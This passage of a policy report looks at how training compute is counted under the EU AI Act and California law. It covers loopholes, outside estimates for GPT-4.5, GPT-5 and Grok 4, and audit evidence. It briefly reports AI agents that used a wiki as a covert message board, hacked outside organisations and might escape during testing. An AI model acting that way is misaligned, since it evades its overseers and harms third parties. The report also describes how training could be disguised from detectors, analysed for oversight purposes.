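A developer can leave out the compute for synthetic text that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text. If the developer published the private text and all the rollouts, it could use this exclusion to argue that its total was only 9.0 × 10^24. Few companies would give competitors 32 trillion tokens of useful training data to avoid a notification, but a company that releases its models openly might.

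The Commission allows a 30% margin because developers lack precise figures, especially before training ends. The true total of 1.12 × 10^25 is within 30% of the developer's figure of 9.4 × 10^24, but using the margin to defend that figure would be a misuse. An estimate must still be the developer's best judgement, and it isn't if the developer knowingly leaves out 30 trillion tokens. The omission should also appear in the developer's record of its assumptions.

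The guidelines handle merged models better than the state laws do. A developer that combines the parameters of several models must include the compute used to train all of them. If it starts from somebody else's parameters, it must also include the compute used to train those. The guidelines don't explicitly say that if the merged models share a base model, the compute used to train that base counts only once.

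They also define a "model" broadly, so that everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model, however many versions the developer releases. If the sibling models from the section on California had used a tenth of the compute, the shared base would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the coding and biology copies 1.5 × 10^24 each. California would treat the copies separately, but the EU may count them as one model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could reply that neither copy has benefited from all of that training.

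The same definition could help the Commission against a developer that distils its own large model to get below the threshold. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. But one reason they give for the broad definition is that techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could argue that the student is a later version of the teacher and already has systemic risk. That argument would not work against a company that distilled another company's model.

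### The one-third rule

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission generally treats the modifying company as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model of unchanged size, this means training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or 12 trillion for Qwen3-8B. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high so that most fine-tuning creates no new duties.

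If the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new version does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. Otherwise the company mostly has to document the modification itself. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough to qualify and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". Cursor's Composer 2 has since far exceeded the one-third threshold.

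Sometimes the company doing the modification doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it. It must then use a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

The substitute is usually much stricter than a third of the base model's actual training compute. If an undisclosed base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is 3 × 10^24, which is 90 times the substitute. A company therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute the base model took, and the original developer's customers have a reason to press for the number.

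The rule works less well when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose company A releases an open-weight model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is about 2.3 × 10^24. Company B trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result. Company C then adds another 2 × 10^24.

| Company | Compute added | Share of A's compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 10^24 | | 7 × 10^24 |
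| B | 2 × 10^24 | 29% | 9 × 10^24 |
| C | 2 × 10^24 | 29% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The final model is above 10^25, but on a simple reading nobody has to notify the Commission. Company A trained a model below 10^25, and companies B and C each did a further round of training that used less than a third of A's compute. If one company had done both rounds, it would have added 57% of A's compute, become the provider and had to count A's compute as well as its own. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3.1, each round would cost about $2.8 million, which is low enough that this could happen without anyone planning it.

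The guidelines do not cover successive modifications. The Commission could close the gap by comparing C's model with the last version that had a provider, which was A's. It could also rely on the rule's underlying principle that a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indication of such a change. Deliberate splitting would be easier to deal with if A had arranged it, because work that another company does on A's behalf counts as A's own.

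### Arguing that a model above 10^25 is harmless

A developer that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. This resembles the exemption in early drafts of California's SB 1047, except that the Commission decides whether the model is exempt, and the developer keeps all its duties until it does.

The developer must provide the evidence. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model's risks still need managing even when its safeguards are good.

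The best argument for most developers will be that their model is less capable than the leading models. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. It will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 that scores well below the best models of 2026 would have a reasonable case, even if it outperforms every model available in 2023.

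If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. A developer that was exempted because its model had weak benchmark scores could therefore lose the exemption after another round of reinforcement learning.

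### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model above 10^25 that its developer has not notified, and fine the developer for failing to notify. It can designate a model below the threshold for having equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

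For models below the threshold, the Commission applies criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A regulator can check several of these facts without knowing anything about the training run, so it need not rely solely on the developer's compute count.

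The count still affects when the duties begin. Suppose the developer in the staged example leaves out its rollouts, calculates 9.4 × 10^24 and releases the model in January 2027 without notifying anyone. In September, the Commission decides that the model has systemic risk. If it proves that the total was above 10^25, the duties applied from when the model crossed the threshold, and the developer has been in breach for more than eight months. If the Commission relies on the model's capabilities under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when it informs the developer. Capabilities are easier to prove, but relying on them gives developers less reason to count carefully.

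A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider an Annex XIII designation after six months. It must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as the release of much stronger models by competitors. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again after another six months.

### Powers to investigate

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, demand access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is $60 million, compared with about $7 million in the New York example.

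Requests for information are the Commission's best tool for checking a developer's conclusion that its model falls below the 10^25 threshold. A developer at 9.4 × 10^24 is still far above 10^23, so it already has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Annex XI of the Act, its technical documentation must include the training compute, and the Commission can ask for that documentation at any time. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission can also fine developers for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

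Open-source developers do not have to keep this technical documentation for models below 10^25, provided they meet the conditions on licensing and publication. So when a developer decides that its open model is under the threshold, it also frees itself from having to keep the record that would best support that decision. The Commission still expects the developer to document its estimate, but its guidelines are not binding.

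The Commission can learn what a model can do by testing it, which is the right evidence for an Annex XIII designation, but testing reveals much less about training. An evaluator with access to the parameters could work out how many are active, but would still need the number of training tokens to estimate pretraining compute. The finished model also contains no record of how many rollouts the developer generated.

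In 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation on how it conducts these tests, selects independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes an earlier draft that provided for access to source code and infrastructure as well as the model. Access to the infrastructure could help resolve a dispute over compute if it included logs of past training jobs.

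### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. His firm represents AI developers in these matters, so he knows how the office has dealt with them. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which engineers could use to report compute that a developer left out of its count.

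Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the first requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not list training compute among the subjects of the requests. She said the safety requests did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

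A series of security incidents then took up much of the Commission's attention. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI filed an incident report after its AI agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In October the German report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) said Brussels had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

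Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into both companies over agents that hacked outside organisations. It raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, but the Commission's guidelines say that risk management must cover a model's whole life, starting with pretraining. The guidelines work well for a model that is later released, but a developer that never releases its model could admit to using 10^26 FLOP and still argue that the Act does not apply.

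In the four months since August, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 or revised its guidelines. This is not surprising in so short a time, and a dispute about compute would probably become public only after a developer contested a request or a fine.

### Whether 10^25 is still the right figure

The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but considers it the most suitable approach for now because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate easily. The Commission may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it is looking for criteria that smaller companies could apply without much work.

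That defence is stronger for the lower threshold, where the consequences are mainly paperwork, than for 10^25. The threshold for systemic risk is supposed to identify models that match the most advanced ones, but it has stayed the same while those models have improved. Training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a growing number of companies can afford to cross the threshold with models far less capable than the most advanced ones. Each company can ask for an exception, but the Commission then has to examine the evidence for each model.

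The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Raising the threshold would exempt companies behind the frontier from the duty to notify, and also some developers of capable distilled models. Adding a benchmark would cover more of those models, but developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly on it.

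## Estimating closed models from outside: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

The European Commission can ask a developer how much compute it used to train a model. Most other people have to estimate it, because the companies with the largest models rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025 without giving their parameter counts, training tokens or chip-hours, and xAI gave only hints about Grok 4. Epoch AI's data suggest that training Grok 4 took more than 10^26 operations and that training GPT-4.5 probably did too. The public evidence on GPT-5 is consistent with a total above or below 10^26.

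### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's architecture and data. For a closed model it usually can't, so it infers the number of chips and the length of the run from company statements, press reports and satellite images, and then assumes a utilisation. Its *Estimation* describes three confidence labels, each standing for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

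| Label | Range | Typical case | Estimates that would settle which side of 10^26 a model is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer published everything except utilisation | Below 3.3 × 10^25 or above 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | The number format is also unknown | Below 10^25 or above 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Epoch has to guess the hardware and the length of the run | Below 3.2 × 10^24 or above 3.1 × 10^27 |

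Even a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^26 therefore leaves room for a true figure of 7 × 10^25.

When Epoch knows too little about the chips, it estimates a closed model's training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the closed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

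Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave more than four times the true figure. Both models scored better than their compute would predict, and a high benchmark score can come from either efficient training or a larger training run. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because extra inference also raises their scores.

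### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's published figures for GPT-4.5 imply totals on different sides of the threshold. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25, apparently from benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch used those figures to calculate the cost and did not convert them into operations. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak speed, they come to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

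Other clues suggest a higher figure than the benchmarks do. *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's page on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters to get enough compute. It also lists OpenAI's prices, which were $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

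| Evidence | Implied compute | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 turned compute into scores about as well as the comparison models |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 40% utilisation |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 5.6 × 10^26 | 40% utilisation |
| Ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | OpenAI achieved the jump, and measured it from GPT-4 |
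| Prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o | 3.8 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Price is proportional to size, and both models had the same number of training tokens |

The price comparison is the weakest of these, since a company can charge more because chips are scarce or it wants fewer customers. The chip estimate is the strongest. Epoch says it has more evidence about the cluster and the length of the training run than about the number of operations.

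There is also good reason to expect the benchmark figure to be too low. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If a large model performs like a smaller one, the benchmark method will give an estimate close to the smaller model's compute.

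GPT-4.5 was therefore probably above the 10^26 threshold, but the error range extends below it. With the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilisation, the total is 9.2 × 10^25.

### GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the better model. Most developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of the later stages, mainly reinforcement learning. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques could let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further needs only $20 million of pretraining.

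That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires more experiments and more training problems, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly in coding. It probably did as much further training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

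The argument is plausible, but it gives no total for GPT-5, and "less than GPT-4.5" could mean anything up to about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's other figures allow a rough calculation. Its range for GPT-4o goes up to 5 × 10^25, and it assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models added between 1% and 30% of their base model's compute. If GPT-5 had a base of 5 × 10^25, an extra 30% would bring the total to 6.5 × 10^25, and the total would reach 10^26 if reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, OpenAI could have gone from 30% to 100% well before August.

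Whether GPT-5 is above the threshold could then depend on how rollouts are counted. Outsiders do not know how many tokens the model generated in training or how OpenAI would count them.

OpenAI's spending is a poor guide to how much compute it used to train GPT-5. Epoch estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but most of that money pays for experiments, which Epoch excludes from a model's training compute. The increase therefore doesn't imply that GPT-5 used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

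### Grok 4

Grok 4 is further from the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, at a cost of $490 million. Epoch extrapolated from what it knew about Grok 3, with assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It relied largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls "often vague". In a research summary, Epoch puts Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and names it the largest known training run.

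The two figures don't fit together very well. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 565 trillion operations a second, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. Epoch's usual range for large training runs is 30% to 50%, and reinforcement learning should lower the average. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

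A much lower figure is possible but requires several pessimistic assumptions at once. For models trained on H800 chips, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. If xAI divided its hours equally between the two stages and achieved the lowest utilisation in each, training Grok 4 took 8.8 × 10^25 operations. At the highest utilisation in each, it would have taken 2.4 × 10^26. Under Epoch's accuracy labels, a total of 5 × 10^26 stays above the threshold if it is accurate to within a factor of three, but could fall below it if the error may be as large as a factor of ten.

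The share of Grok 4's training compute that went to reinforcement learning is less certain than the total. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A slide at the launch seemed to show that pretraining compute had stayed the same and that reinforcement learning now used as much, but it did not make clear whether "compute" meant operations or time on the chips.

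Epoch's totals imply that reinforcement learning made up a much smaller share of Grok 4's training compute. Its estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26, only 4 × 10^25 less than for Grok 4. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold, that difference is nine times what Grok 3 used for reinforcement learning, so Grok 4 used about 4.4 × 10^25 for it.

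| Assumption | Share of Grok 4's operations from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Epoch's two totals, equal pretraining and a tenfold increase | 9% |
| Equal chip-hours, with chips a quarter as fast in reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Equal chip-hours, with chips half as fast | 33% |
| Equal operations | 50% |

The 9% estimate is sensitive to error because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If Grok 4's total was 5.4 × 10^26, well within the error, the share would be 16%. A share between a fifth and a third seems most likely, because it gives weight to the slide while allowing for slower chips. The exact share hardly matters for coverage, because even if half of Epoch's total was reinforcement learning, pretraining alone would have taken 2.5 × 10^26.

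### Models released in 2026

Outsiders mostly estimate the training compute of the newest models from data-centre capacity. Informal estimates for Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI model code-named Spud are about 10^27 FLOP. They assume the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, which gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is how much compute the companies could have used, so it is weak evidence of how much they did use.

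Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. At that rate, and with Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4's training, the site could reach 10^26 operations in about six days. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice the site's capacity by the end of 2026.

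Spending leads to the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. Much of the money goes to running models for customers, but Anthropic could clearly afford many training runs above the threshold. Its spending doesn't show which models those were. A mid-sized model in the same product range could have taken 6 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

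Computing capacity is better evidence for ruling a company out than for ruling it in. A start-up that has raised $50 million in total and gets no chips for free can't have paid for a training run of 10^26 operations. It could still have built on someone else's model, in which case its coverage depends on whether the law counts the original developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of only five of the largest developers, which are almost certainly covered. A regulator would learn more from similar estimates for the next twenty largest.

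### How many models are above 10^26

Published accounts of California's law disagree about whether it covers any model. The Brookings explainer says no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, whereas the Carnegie Endowment's article of October 2025 says outside analysts count a few that do. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes two above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 and probably GPT-4.5 would bring the number to four.

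Carnegie's version is better than Brookings's. The law applies to the compute that a developer used, whether or not the developer published the figure. Epoch labels its Grok 3 estimate high-precision, and even a third of it would be 1.5 × 10^26. Opus 4 is a weaker example, because Epoch calls that estimate speculative and says the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Brookings could defend its answer if it counted only models whose developers had published a total.

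The uncertainty is just as large at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch identified 33 models above it and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not confidently rule out.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the size of each year's largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many developers stay close to it. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models per year, drew that many at random from the distribution, and counted those above the threshold.

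| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Spending on the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These figures include only publicly known models that Epoch considers notable, and they count a base model and its later versions as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1. More releases could therefore need a report under the state laws than these figures suggest. The laws would cover far fewer companies than models, because each large developer trains several models.

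The median may be too high for 2027. The forecast assumes that the compute of the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, but four months after publishing it, Epoch observed that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a separate forecast to 2028, but it uses the same Epoch dataset and so has the same gaps. Both forecasts will be difficult to score because so few developers publish compute figures.

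### Working back from pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Outsiders had not had this kind of evidence before. The paper measures prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among at each step. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws relate to compute, so one might try to estimate the number of operations used to train each model from its loss.

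*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. OpenAI must therefore have used far more compute, made its training much more efficient, or done some of both.

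The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the explanation is fairly ordinary. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and also catch up on compute. Spud appeared at about the point where the line bends, and OpenAI's president described it as the result of two years of research, which fits this explanation. But gw doesn't estimate how much of the fall came from compute, which a regulator would need to know.

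Suppose a new model has the same loss as one that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train two years earlier. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates, the new model needed about 1.06 × 10^26 operations. If it doubles every 13 months, the model needed 8.3 × 10^25. Both rates are reasonable, but only the slower one puts the model above the threshold.

The 13-month figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12 and better model design by a factor of 3.7, a combined 44-fold reduction in six years. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the state threshold, so the rate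 may be quite different for large models. The importance of data is still a problem for outsiders, who can often infer something about a model's size from its price and speed but very little about the quality of its training text.

OpenAI's record also covers only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. In a clearer example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which uses compute that the laws count but the loss figures don't reflect.

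The measurements are also uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model's loss per token can rise even if it predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The company also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

Pachocki published the record while proposing that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not publish it to help anyone estimate compute. Such a limit would catch efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks, such as giving developers a reason to shift effort from pretraining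 to reinforcement learning.

A developer could convert its own loss figures into compute fairly accurately, because it knows the compute, data and methods behind each of its earlier models. Outsiders have only the published curve, and as training becomes more efficient, they can infer less from a model's abilities about how much compute its training used.

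## A disputed classification worked through: the records that could settle it

Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue says that its new model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The developer has no other model near 10^26, so it publishes nothing under California's law. The state's attorney general then learns that the developer rented 30,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 64.8 million chip-hours.

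| | 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation | 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations possible in 90 days | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Days needed for 8 × 10^25 | 78 | 45 |
| Days left over | 12 | 45 |
| Further days needed to reach 10^26 | 20 | 11 |

If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic, its classification is probably right. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take a utilisation of just over 43%, slightly above Meta's best for Llama 3.1 405B. With 8-bit arithmetic, 22% would be enough.

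### What chip time can prove

A chip can't exceed its peak speed, so a small enough rental rules out a large training run. If the developer had rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations, even at their full 8-bit speed. The attorney general could close the case after checking that the developer had no other chips and had not built on somebody else's model.

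As with the cluster reports under the 2023 executive order, a large total doesn't prove one large run, because the chips may have done other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that training and other AI work consist of the same basic arithmetic at the chip level. It proposes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that too little is left for a prohibited run. In the 8-bit case, the developer would have to account for at least 34 of the 45 days left over.

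*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a way to stop a developer from leaving jobs out. Software would issue a certificate for each job, recording the chip-hours it used. If the regulator knew the total chip-hours from another source, the developer would have to hand over every certificate to account for them all.

### How much compute the developer used

The best records for this question are the logs of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to work. They normally show when each job started and stopped, how many chips it had and who submitted it. The training program's own logs usually add the number format and the tokens processed per second. Suppose these logs show 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, and the following jobs:

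- 45 days of pretraining, which the developer counted;
- 15 days of further training, labelled as research;
- 30 days of small experiments and customer requests.

The developer could have edited its logs, but not the cloud company's invoices. The invoices show only how many chips the developer rented and for how long, so the attorney general can use them to check whether the logs are complete, but not to establish the number of operations. If the invoices come to 64.8 million chip-hours and the logs to 50 million, the attorney general should ask about the other 14.8 million.

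Electricity records give a rougher check on whether the chips were busy. Researchers have also tried to recognise training from moment-to-moment changes in power use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe on the power supply of a single H200 chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, on machines with up to eight chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole site.

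| Study | Result without disguise | Result when the operator disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training from other work | Caught at least 99% of training for three of four disguises, after the researchers had trained the detector on other disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest workloads |
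| Kimpson and colleagues | Caught at least 96% of training in five-minute observations, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% of runs over a full day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

The site meter works because the chips in a large run calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. An operator can obscure this rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but Kimpson and colleagues found that in small-scale training, the strongest version of this method required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip site. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

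These methods would add little in the invented case, because nobody had installed a suitable meter before the run and the developer admits that it trained a model. They would also tend to miss rollouts, because generating text during training looks like answering customers. They are more useful against a company that claims to have done no large-scale training.

### Which runs belong to the model

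At the same speed, the 15-day research job performed about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. If it contributed to the released model, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 and the model is above the threshold. Both sides now accept the operation counts for each job but disagree about which jobs to include in the total.

Checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save during training, are the best evidence here. Each job's log should show which checkpoint it loaded and which it saved. The 15 days count if the research job loaded the final checkpoint from pretraining and the released model came from the research job's last checkpoint. They don't count if the released model came straight from pretraining. The attorney general can test the developer's account by comparing the released parameters with the checkpoints.

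Experiment records can fill gaps in this history. Engineers keep notes, charts and test results for their training jobs, and a note such as "use the research checkpoint for the launch" would be hard for the developer to explain away. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job and produces a signed record of the model, data and settings, so that an outsider can detect later changes. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for images and tables of data, and it can't record a job that the developer runs elsewhere.

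Budget approvals are good evidence of what the developer intended, though they can't prove that the work took place. If managers approved 60 days of training for this one model before the training began, the "research" label looks like it was added later. The developer's intent also matters under California's definition of a frontier developer.

### Which model it came from

If the earliest checkpoint already contains a trained model, the developer may have started from an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Adding the developer's own 8 × 10^25 operations brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, even without the research job. It is unclear from California's wording whether either company would then be a frontier developer.

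An expert who has both models' parameters can compare them directly. A fine-tuned copy's parameters usually stay close to its parent's, whereas separately trained models start from different random numbers and end up with largely unrelated parameters. The comparison is harder if the developer trained the copy for a long time or rearranged its layers.

If the developer won't release the new model's parameters, the attorney general can compare its outputs with those of the suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 5% to 10% of the models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent, and it missed 10% to 20% of the models that were derived from it. The test is accurate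 enough to justify asking for the checkpoints, but it would be weak as the only evidence in court.

Those error rates are for fine-tuning and similar changes, so they don't apply to distillation. A student model has its own parameters, and comparing them with the teacher's may show no link. Its answers may resemble the teacher's, but that can also happen because both models learned from the same public text, some of it generated by other models. Better evidence would be the student's training data, or a record from the company that developed the teacher showing that a customer bought billions of tokens. Under the current state laws, proving distillation would not by itself change the student's compute total.

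### Getting hold of the records

California's general law on departmental investigations lets the attorney general issue subpoenas before he sues, although SB 53 gives him no special power of inspection. The US Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate simply to check that a company is obeying the law, so he would have a good argument that he needn't first prove that SB 53 covers the company. The subpoena must still be relevant and reasonably specific, and if the company refuses to comply, he has to ask a judge to enforce it. A subpoena for one cluster's scheduler logs over 90 days is much easier to defend than one for every document about compute.

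He can also question engineers under oath. Narrow questions work best, such as which checkpoint the launch team loaded on a particular date, because he can compare the answer with the logs. If he instead asks how many operations the model took, an engineer can honestly give a total that leaves out the research job.

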